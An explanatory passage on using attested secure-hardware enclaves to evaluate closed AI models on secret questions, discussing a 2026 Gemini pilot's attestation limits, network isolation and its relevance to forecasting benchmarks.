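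*TRUCE* (2024) proposed testing private models on private questions in this kind of hardware. The same year, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried it with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with a company's own closed model and another organisation's secret questions. Its partners included AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark.

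The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI supplied AILuminate questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

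The attestation was less complete than the design called for. Trask and colleagues wanted the model owner's hidden code to use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Gemini depends on Google's own code as well as open-source libraries, and replacing that code would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of it, and knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its hash matched the published source.

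For a time-masked test, the most important question is whether the enclave could reach the internet. Trask and colleagues say that outbound messages from software in an enclave should be removed or tightly limited. The program serving Gemini received its requests through a channel between programs on the same machine, so the questions didn't have to cross a network to reach the model. But Trask and colleagues don't report blocking all outbound connections during the tests, and the uninspected code could in principle have opened one. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that Gemini had no way to search.

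The partners wanted to keep the questions from leaking, whereas a forecasting test has to keep later information from reaching the model. An enclave that provably kept every question inside would also rule out live web search, because a search sends out a query that usually contains part of the question.

An attested enclave with no outbound connection could still hold a store of recent pages that the provider had loaded with the model. To exclude that, the attestation would have to cover all the data in the enclave, including the weights, and the provider would have to publish the hashes before the events in the test. Suppose Google had published them on 10 April 2026, six days before the Hugo finalists were announced. If an enclave with the same hashes and no outbound connection ran the Hugo question in December, the list of finalists couldn't be in the model's training data or in any stored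 page. This would be almost as good as downloading the weights, and it would work for a closed model.

The evaluator would still have to trust the hardware. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, or someone obtains the chip's secret keys. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. Its services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires more trust in Google. A forecasting test would be more convincing on another company's cloud, with an independent check of the report.

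Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review take much more effort. NCC Group (2025), for example, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, another Google system that uses secure hardware, without covering the underlying secure computing platform. The largest models also need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to such clusters.

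An evaluator using an enclave also tests a separate copy of the model. Customers reach a different copy through the API, behind the provider's usual middleware. A clean score from the enclave would therefore show how well the model forecasts, but it wouldn't validate scores that others obtained through the API.
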